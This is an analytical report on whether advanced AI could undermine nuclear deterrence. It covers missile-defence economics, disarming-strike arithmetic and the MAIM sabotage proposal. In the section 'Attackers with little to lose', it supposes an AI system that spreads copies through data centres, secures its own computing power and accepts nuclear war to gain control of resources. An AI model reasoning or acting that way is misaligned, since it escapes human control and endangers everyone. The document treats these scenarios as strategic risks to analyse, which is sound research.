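To "engage" a missile means only to shoot at it. The Congressional Budget Office warned that this does not guarantee an intercept, according to Uncrowned Armory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that the office also expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm its whole hypothetical system.

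### What supporters expect from a partial shield

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects the estimate and puts the cost at $185 billion. In Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026), he says outside analysts take equipment the United States already deploys overseas and scale it up to the size of the country. A day earlier, David Mosher of the budget office had defended the estimate, saying his staff had priced the president's order using current technology and that knowing more about the programme's plans would not change the result.

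Guetlein's objection is stronger for the ground-based layers than for the orbiting interceptors, which nobody has deployed. He has doubts about the orbiting interceptors himself. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes him telling lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. Without the space layer, the budget office's system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but the United States would have to rely on midcourse and terminal defences.

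Guetlein also said the programme had shot down every target in a July 2026 test. This is weak evidence that it could stop a real attack. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), another general explains that the first large tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons.

The programme's near-term aim is more modest than the one in the president's order. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage should deter a strike on America's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. This resembles the usual argument for partial defence. In its 2022 missile defence review, the Biden administration wanted defences to reassure allies, prevent small nuclear attacks meant as coercion, make an attacker less sure of success and reduce the damage if deterrence failed. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic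 and International Studies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect a whole country all the time.

A partial defence can be worth having against ordinary explosives. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, around half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies stopped perhaps 60 to 80% of the others. The damage was slight. If the missiles that got through had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed several cities.

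Partial missile defence undermines one of the weaker side's best tactics, which is to raise the risk of war in small steps. If the defence can probably stop one or two missiles, a country that wants to frighten its opponent with a limited strike must fire many more, and the strike then looks like the start of an all-out war. A leading power with such a defence could be bolder in a dispute over an island or a border, even though it would still have no protection against full retaliation.

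### Defence after a first strike

A missile defence that would barely reduce a full attack could stop a much larger share of the few missiles left after a disarming strike. Suppose a rival has 300 single-warhead missiles, and the leading power can engage up to 20 at once and stops 90% of those it engages (invented figures). If the rival fires them all at once, 282 get through.

Now suppose the leading power strikes first, with a 99% chance of destroying each missile. On average three survive, and each has a 10% chance of getting past the shield. The shield raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation completely from about 5% to 74%, the same chance it would have without a shield if its first strike were 99.9% likely to destroy each missile.

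That still leaves a 26% chance of losing at least one city. If a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker, the shield would have to stop more than 98% of the surviving missiles before the attack became worthwhile. No defence has come close to that rate against nuclear-armed missiles, and the attacker could not test its shield under realistic conditions beforehand.

The missiles that survive a first strike might also be the hardest to stop. Submarines are the most likely to survive, and a single Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, more than the budget office's space layer could engage at once. A damaged command network could help the defence, though, by causing the surviving missiles to launch at scattered times.

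Planners in a rival country have to consider that the leading power could strike first and then intercept the surviving missiles, even if it does not intend to. The American Physical Society's panel noted that the United States planned to have 60 warships able to carry a type of interceptor that destroyed one long-range target in a 2020 test under favourable conditions. The interceptors on these ships and on land would together far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. The panel thinks this has given China a reason to enlarge and diversify its arsenal.

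### How a rival can respond

The simplest response is to build more missiles or put more warheads on each one, but decoys are cheaper. In the example above, if each of the three surviving missiles also released nine convincing decoys, the shield would have 20 shots for 30 objects. Its chance of stopping all three warheads would fall from 73% to about 20%.

Other responses depend on the kind of defence. Faster-burning engines and sudden changes of course make boost-phase interception harder. Russia has announced weapons that avoid the usual flight path, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. A country could also fire short-range missiles from ships near the defender's coast.

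A rival could attack the shield itself. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* points out that orbiting interceptors would pass over hostile countries on predictable paths about every 90 minutes, and that the budget office did not include the cost of protecting them. The rival would need to destroy only the 20 or so interceptors, out of 7,800, that were within reach of its launch sites. This would open a gap for a few minutes, about as long as a missile's engines burn.

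The United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent this kind of competition with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It banned nationwide defences and interceptors in space, and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 agreement cut this to one site. The reasoning was that if neither side could block retaliation, neither would need more missiles to be sure it could retaliate. The treaty removed one reason for the arms race but did not stop it, and both countries added thousands of warheads over the following decade. The United States withdrew in 2002, citing the threat from countries such as North Korea. In 2016 Congress deleted the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that American defences should be able to stop.

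### The danger of a half-built shield

A defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only if it is nearly perfect, and its owner has to allow for the possibility that it will fail. Rivals still react as soon as construction starts, because they have to assume that it will work.

This can make a crisis more dangerous. In the 300-missile example, the rival could land 282 warheads by firing first, but an average of only 0.3 if it waited for the leading power to strike. A government that thought war was likely would have a strong reason to fire first. The budget office also raised the possibility that a shield could deter small attacks while encouraging large ones, since only a large attack would be certain to get through.

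The American Physical Society's panel warned that rivals might also attack or sabotage the shield's first orbiting interceptors to prevent the rest from following. It expected a full system to take a decade or more to design and build, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. If a power could finish one in a year, rivals would have less time to add missiles and more reason to act immediately.

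The leading power could reduce these dangers by choosing a defence that cannot reach its main rivals' missiles. For example, interceptors on drones near North Korea could shoot down missiles launched from there without threatening existing Russian or Chinese intercontinental missiles. But such a system would not protect the leading power from Russian or Chinese retaliation.

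## Would a large lead in AI end mutual vulnerability?

The engineering studies of disarming strikes and missile shields mostly assume known technologies that rivals improve at similar speeds. A country far ahead in AI might invent new weapons and sensors, or build existing ones much faster and more cheaply than its rivals. Whether this would free it from the fear of retaliation depends on how quickly it can turn better AI into working military systems and how quickly its rivals can adapt. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, treated the comparison between these speeds as the critical question in their interview with 80,000 Hours.

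Suppose the leader needs *a* years to field a system that threatens a rival's nuclear forces. The rival notices *n* years after the leader starts and needs another *c* years to field a countermeasure. If *n* + *c* is larger than *a*, the rival is vulnerable for *n* + *c* − *a* years.

Whether a rival can respond in time depends partly on how long the leader's project takes and how soon the rival notices it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shield of orbiting interceptors takes three years to build. A rival that notices after six months and spends 18 months fitting decoys to its missiles will be ready a year before the shield is. But suppose that in three months the leader builds software that finds missile launchers in satellite images it already collects. If the rival takes a year to notice and six months to change how it moves its launchers, it is exposed for 15 months. Winter-Levy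 similarly argues that rivals can see new factories and satellites but may never learn of a breakthrough in processing intelligence.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this time is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

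AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from its own models. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Partly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who expects the systems that emerge from such a feedback loop to develop new weapons very quickly and to overpower human civilisation easily in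 a conflict.

AI's progress is less impressive on work that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. In military research, engineers can check a missile's flight path in a simulation, but nobody can check in advance whether a plan to disarm China would work.

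### From software to satellites and submarines

When ideas can be tested quickly and for little money, it becomes worth testing ones that will probably fail. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory give the example of breaking codes by finding a faster way to factor large numbers. Six mathematicians might at best produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, which would be worthwhile even if each idea had only a tiny chance of working. The three think the same approach could yield new ways of identifying undersea vehicles. That would be harder, because a method that works in a simulated ocean may not work in a real one.

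Turning an idea into a working machine also takes time. Suppose a satellite network would take six years, three for design and analysis and three for manufacture and launch. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the project would still take 3.3 years, and it would take three even if design were instant. In those three years, at METR's doubling rate, the length of the tasks AI could handle would grow about a thousandfold. AI could also design better factories and robots, but someone would have to build them first.

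Slow construction also hampers the defender. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning has relied on weapons programmes keeping pace with science, and that AI will make this impossible. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If an adversary's AI found a new weakness every year, the United States could not rebuild its forces quickly enough to fix each one. Generous and colleagues therefore recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including types of weapon that the United States developed but never deployed. They accept that this could start a dangerous arms race.

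The leader therefore has its best chance of ending mutual vulnerability when its breakthrough needs little new hardware and its rival can respond only by building a new submarine. A rival that can protect itself with cheap changes is in a much stronger position.

### Why deterrence might survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect many of the defender's remedies to be cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's. The defender can also corrupt the data used to train the leader's AI, for example by changing how its own missiles and decoys behave in test flights. Some obstacles are physical, and better software will not remove them. Seawater blocks radar, and finding a command bunker 700 metres underground is of little use if the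 bunker would survive a nuclear explosion directly above it.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that crude weapons are hard to interfere with. The first nuclear bombs contained no computers, missiles can fly with 1950s technology, and nobody can hack a warhead not connected to a network. They were responding to the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he might be right, but warn against assuming that AI can do anything, however difficult. In their view, if deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, though it may win wars whose stakes are too low to justify a nuclear exchange.

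Orders to fire pass through networks, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a deterrent. But an attacker that keeps malicious software inside a rival's command system risks discovery, and it cannot test the software there without seeming to start a war. It has to practise on a model of the network, and the model's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a design that the rival guards closely.

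Even if an AI system could find every weapon, a leader would have to trust it enough to act. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads on that assurance, without any rehearsal. If the harm from retaliation would be twenty times what the attacker could gain, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 4.8%. Suppose the system estimates that chance at 1%, but the president sees a 10% chance that China has fooled the system, in which case retaliation is certain. The president's own estimate is then about 11%, well above the threshold. Improving the system until it reported 0.01% would only reduce the president's estimate to about 10%.

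A government could partly check the system's list of weapons without attacking, for instance by comparing predicted launcher positions with reports from spies. This would help to show that the listed weapons are real, but it would not reveal a submarine missing from both the list and the spies' reports.

The argument also depends on the president being sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that people often trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A president who had watched AI solve one famous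 problem after another might be easier to convince than Lalwani expects.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are most confident in their answer if AI progress is gradual. They accept that it could change if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months. Even then, they expect armed forces to need much longer to test new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps. Leaders would also weigh nuclear war, a danger they understand, against the much vaguer danger of falling behind in AI.

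### Could cheap engineering reverse the costs?

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks deterrence has survived because disarming a rival, though physically possible, costs too much. In June 2026 he argued that, by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the leader's cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 and the missile's did not change, the leader would spend ten cents on defence for each dollar its rival spent on missiles. The same savings could pay for the satellites and underwater drones needed to hunt submarines.

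His main evidence is what two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend their money on:

| Type of spending | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Overheads such as finance, legal work and sales | 21–22% |
| Making and launching the product | 31–51% |

Most of the work in the first two rows is mental. The price of bought-in parts, in the third row, also covers mental work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products because they involve more paperwork and every human engineer needs a security clearance, whereas an AI model would need only one for all its copies.

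Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, but the example needs a hundredfold saving to cut an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold saving would bring it down only to $1 million, the price of the missile. If AI eliminated all research and overhead costs at the two companies, their total costs would fall by a factor of between two and about three. To cut total costs tenfold, they would also have to make production 68 to 80% cheaper. The star tracker suggests that this is possible for some parts, but star trackers are expensive partly because companies make so few of them. A programme that bought tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread its engineering costs over many units, leaving less for AI to save.

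Pimpale also assumes that only the leader's costs fall. The result is very sensitive to this:

| Leader's costs fall by a factor of | Rival's costs fall by a factor of | Interceptor | Missile | Leader spends per rival dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| 10 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 | 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| 10 | 3 | $1 million | $330,000 | $3 |
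| 10 | 10 | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |

China has its own AI industry, so its costs would probably fall too. Even a country without one could use freely available models, which Generous and colleagues judged in late 2025 to be not far behind those of the leading companies. The starting ratio in Pimpale's example is also optimistic for the defence. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the ratio for orbiting interceptors is about 3,000 to one, so a tenfold saving would leave it at 300 to one.

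His argument is stronger against a poor rival. The leader can afford to spend more than its rival on each weapon it cancels, as long as the ratio of their spending stays below the ratio of their wealth. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times Russia's, so Russia could lose a contest in which each side had to match the other's spending to cancel its weapons. If the leader struck first, its shield would also have to stop only the surviving missiles. A tenfold saving on everything needed for that strike might matter more than the price of interceptors alone.

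A rival would have years of warning of a programme on this scale, and Pimpale considers how it might respond. It could build more weapons, but each new silo might by then cost more than the means of destroying it. It could try to slow the leader's AI programme before the gap became too large. Or it could propose a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, though he doubts that a country about to escape mutual vulnerability would sign one.

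### Do arsenals only buy time?

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It considers a leader unlikely to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one attack, and missile defence too expensive and slow to work alone. But it finds it plausible that an attack could destroy most of the weapons and a shield could then stop the rest. On this view, a nuclear arsenal protects its owner only until the leader's technology advances far enough, and the important question is what the owner does before then.

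The essay argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly. In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles then, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could adapt, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first. A large jump in military research could produce the same situation.

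China would probably escape, because it could use its own AI to improve its forces while the United States was still unsure that a first strike would work. Those improvements would prolong the uncertainty and give China time to make more. Russia has far more warheads but very little AI industry. According to the essay, its economy and armed forces would probably become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplied it with models and computers. Small nuclear powers have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and they depend more on trade. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

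The ranking is convincing about who could adapt fastest, but less convincing about what happens to the rest. If netting and decoys remain effective, a country can use its extra time even without advanced AI. The essay's example of a nuclear power losing to a richer rival is the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the strain of an arms race. Its arsenal did not save the government, but nobody conquered the country, and Russia kept the weapons. Winter-Levy cites North Korea as evidence that wealth alone gives limited leverage. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength and still cannot make it concede on the issues it cares about most.

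### How fear can do damage before anyone has a decisive lead

A rival can act before it has proof that its weapons are vulnerable. Goldstein and Salib expect a frightened government to give more officers the authority to launch, or to build a system that fires automatically unless it regularly receives a coded message. They also suggest that a weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, which would cause a nuclear winter that no missile defence could prevent. This threat is doubtful, since a remote site would have little to burn. A state could make the threat more credible with bombs designed to spread long-lasting radiation, but its own people would be the first to suffer.

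Horowitz argues that countries confident of their ability to retaliate have little reason to take such risks with AI, while vulnerable ones, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation attractive. Dictators have a further motive, because automation removes people who might refuse an order to fire. But Horowitz also gives reasons for caution about this prediction: armed forces want systems that work, leaders dislike losing control of escalation, and software that detects a launch sooner could give them more time to think. He considers the evidence too thin to settle this, and his article is about algorithms built for particular tasks, not AGI.

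Uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the danger. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI has no comparable unit to count and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. Two countries could therefore go to war each expecting to win. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome a rival's countermeasures. But they warn that fear of a disarming strike, even if mistaken, could make a government quick to fire.

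### Attackers with little to lose

The arguments above assume that the attacker would hate to lose its cities. One reader of the essay on the second strike objected that an AI system might not. Its computers could be spread over a wide area, and surviving copies or backups could replace those destroyed. Such a system might accept the loss of 99% of its own side if its enemies lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition.

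This changes the loss term in the deterrence condition. An attack pays when the chance of retaliation is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the net loss if the victim retaliates. Suppose the attacker keeps its prize even after retaliation, and let D be the damage it suffers, measured by its own values. Then L = D − G, and the threshold becomes simply G/D:

| Damage from retaliation, as the attacker values it | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
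|---|---|
| 21 times the gain | 4.8% |
| Twice the gain | 50% |
| Equal to the gain | 100% |
| Less than the gain | No chance is high enough |

An AI system that cares only about controlling resources could easily be in the last row. If it held a tenth of the world's resources and expected to end up with all of them, it would stand to gain nine times as much as it could lose. Making retaliation more certain, with hidden submarines or automatic launch systems, would not deter it.

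Human rulers could move in the same direction. The essay's author replied that a government that values its citizens' lives needs an overwhelming lead before it will attack, while one that mainly values its future power needs a much smaller one. Once machines do most of the work, rulers in deep shelters may also have less practical reason to protect civilians. The author thought this was more likely to make them reckless in disputes over resources than to make them start a nuclear war deliberately.

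The main objection is that neither kind of attacker is as independent as this suggests. A backup needs a computer to run on, and computers need power stations, replacement chips from a small number of very complex factories, and people to mine materials and repair equipment. A rival could aim its surviving missiles at these instead of at homes. Rulers in a bunker also depend on officers and engineers whose families live outside it. And an attacker that lost 99% of its strength would have little defence against any country that had stayed out of the war.

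How long this dependence will last is uncertain. Generous and colleagues think threats of force may stop working once an uncontrolled AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. Until then, the AI has something to lose. But a system that had spread secretly through data centres around the world, including some in the victim's country, would be very hard to punish with nuclear weapons even if it still needed human technicians. An AI that could build and run its own factories would no longer need those technicians.

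## Can rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it?

If advanced AI might free its owner from the fear of retaliation, rivals have a reason to stop its development before that point. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use this incentive for deterrence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set it out in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*.

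### The proposal

The three feared that one state would build superintelligence first, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of mental work. That state could then invent weapons faster than others could respond, perhaps including ways around nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger whether or not the state kept control, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises of peaceful use would not help, because Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

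Rivals would begin with espionage, move on to covert interference, and attack data centres openly only if milder measures failed. The most severe step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the leader a chance to stop and shows that the rivals are serious.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that the great powers were already approaching this position. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The original paper recommended that states preserve this situation by telling each other what they would not tolerate, accepting inspections, and not protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

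Some readers objected to this mixture of prediction and advice. One commenter on the online post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* thought the paper kept presenting its authors' preferences as inevitable. The prediction also has little visible support so far. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why states have not already gone beyond restricting exports to threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. Covert sabotage would be hard for outsiders to see, but threats have to be noticed to work.

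### How it differs from mutually assured destruction

The name MAIM recalls mutually assured destruction (MAD). But under MAD, states retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to prevent a capability from appearing. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

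| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | A rival's AI project coming too close to dominance, a matter of judgement |
| Certainty of effect | Surviving warheads would almost certainly devastate cities | Sabotage might fail or cause only a delay |
| Attribution | The victim must know whom to strike back at | The saboteur knows its target, and may prefer to stay hidden |
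| Timing | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
| What is destroyed | Cities and their people | Computers, data and months of work |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the two schemes on seven conditions and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them. One reason they give is that sabotage is hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a scheme based on prevention does not need attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter its owner even if nobody would learn who sabotaged it. They are right about covert sabotage, but attribution still matters afterwards, because a leader that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

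A threat to sabotage a dangerous project is also easier to believe, in one respect, than a threat to retaliate after an attack, because sabotage done in time removes the danger to the government that carries it out, while a government whose cities are already in ruins gains little by firing back.

However, if rivals only sabotage the project, the leader loses little by trying. In an earlier critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that a state that halts its programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If dominance is worth 100 times what the project costs, and the leader risks nothing but the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 99% of the time. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to include threats of wider harm, which would make it much more dangerous.

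Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not deter the leader. The leader would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. If it refused to negotiate and kept going, its rivals would also know what it intended.

### Knowing when to act

Hendrycks has suggested that no state should cross the line into an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. But research becomes automated gradually, so it may be hard to tell when a state has crossed that line. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, could only roughly estimate the speedup at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A leader could also advance in steps too small for any one to seem to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing.

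In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, Rehman compares detecting the first superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. Paper filters on American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly was over. Rehman doubts that the first superintelligence will leave any such trace, and thinks governments may take some time to agree that it exists.

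Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that deterrence needs a precise line. They note that American generals have indicated a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence for MAIM, because a rival has little to gain from blacking out American cities in peacetime, so even a vague threat is enough to deter it. A state might gamble on defying a vague threat if its project could secure world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that rivals would have a chance to respond, since most projections put the gap between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years. MIRI notes that others think a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and react.

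Inspections would help, and the original paper argued that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat isn't credible unless a state can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it can't tell without inspections. States could instead draw the line earlier, at something visible. MIRI suggests chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, and a defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested large underground data centres. However, an earlier line would also hold back many harmless uses of AI.

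*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a faster race would make misjudgement less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far ahead anyone is, so a quick and fairly open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments careless about safety. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but countries that expect sabotage have a strong reason to be secretive.

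### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can already sabotage the most advanced projects, and that guarding against this would take developers a lot of time and effort. The disagreement is partly about the aim, since halting one leading project requires far less destruction than crippling a country's whole AI industry. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that even one project would be harder to disrupt if its developers learned to spread training across many sites or moved it underground.

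Developers can also recover from an attack, because they save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, according to MIRI, American and Chinese players have often sabotaged each other, which has slowed both sides without stopping either, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

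A laggard may only need to delay the leader. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so an attack that delayed the leader by six months would have eliminated its lead. The laggard could also steal the leader's trained model, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything. But if the leader recovered and pulled ahead again, the laggard would have to repeat the sabotage. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that five attempts would all succeed would be only 59%, and one failure might be enough for the leader to complete its bid for dominance.

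### Who would deter whom?

The leader can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative than a cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the possibility of being dominated later to a high risk of nuclear war now.

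The three RAND critics feared that both sides would watch each other's laboratories with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state able to finish before its rival attacked could then block the attack, which would give both sides a reason to hurry. Mueller, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state that already had AGI might attack to stop others from catching up. American officials considered preventive war in the 1940s for much the same reason.

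Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country such as Russia, with little AI industry of its own, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed steps and regular talks would make such a war less likely. This is a good defence of the talks but a weaker one of the threats, because a government that had not been worried about AI could take a rival's plans to attack data centres as preparation for war.

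James Fearon, another contributor to the same volume, doubts that the underlying fear is justified, because he expects a well-prepared nuclear power to find a way around whatever its rivals' AI produces. If missile defences became nearly perfect, for instance, that country could turn to underwater vehicles or smuggled bombs. Governments that shared his view would have much less reason to attack anyone's AI project. But Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more than its actual capabilities.

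Mazarr proposes that rivals, instead of remaining vulnerable to each other, promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and also disperse and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. This should reduce the temptation to attack, but rivals who cannot sabotage a project also cannot stop it. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. Someone who expects a sudden leap has good reason to reject his advice.

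### When would a laggard choose sabotage?

A simple example with invented figures shows how these considerations interact. A laggard rates domination by the leader as a loss of 100 and a major war as a loss of 200. It thinks that the leader's project has a chance p of ending in domination if nobody interferes, and it has three options:

- **Waiting** costs nothing unless the project succeeds, so the expected loss is 100p.
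- **Sabotage** has a 10% chance of starting a war. If there is no war, it stops the project half the time. The expected loss is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100p, or 20 + 45p.
- **Bargaining** means that both sides slow down, which costs the laggard 10 in lost benefits from its own AI. There is a 60% chance that the leader secretly carries on. The expected loss is 10 + 60p.

| Laggard's expected loss | p = 10% | p = 40% | p = 80% |
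|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | **10** | 40 | 80 |
| Sabotage | 24.5 | 38 | **56** |
| Bargaining, 60% chance of cheating | 16 | **34** | 58 |
| Bargaining, 20% chance of cheating | 12 | 18 | 26 |

The bold figures show the best choice when inspections are poor. The laggard should wait if p is below 25%, bargain if it is between 25% and 67%, and sabotage if it is higher. If inspections cut the chance of cheating to 20%, bargaining is better than sabotage at every value of p, and better than waiting when p is above 12.5%.

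Suppose the laggard doesn't know how far the leader has got, and thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. If it has to decide at once, it should act as though p were 40%, and bargain. But if its spies will learn the true figure next month, it can wait and turn to sabotage only if p turns out to be 70%. Waiting lowers its expected loss from 34 to about 31, but stops being worthwhile if there is more than about a 35% chance that next month will be too late for either sabotage or a deal. A laggard with poor intelligence therefore has reason to wait when AI is advancing slowly, but to act at once when it is advancing quickly.

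A deal also needs the leader's consent. Suppose p is 80% and the leader values domination at 50, war at −200 and a mutual slowdown at zero. Racing ahead is then worth 40 to the leader if the laggard does nothing, but −2 if the laggard responds with sabotage. The threat is just strong enough to make the leader prefer a deal. If the leader valued domination at 100, racing would be worth 16 even with sabotage, so it would race despite the risk.

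Better protection can remove the threat. If the leader hardens its data centres so that sabotage works only 10% of the time, the laggard would expect to lose about 85 by attacking and 80 by waiting. The leader would then have no reason to believe that the laggard would attack.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, roughly estimates how likely this kind of deterrence is to work in practice. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen, even though he considers each step likely. The figures are personal judgements. MAIM could also matter without all three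 steps, since an American government that refused to back down might end up in a war.

### The Manhattan Trap

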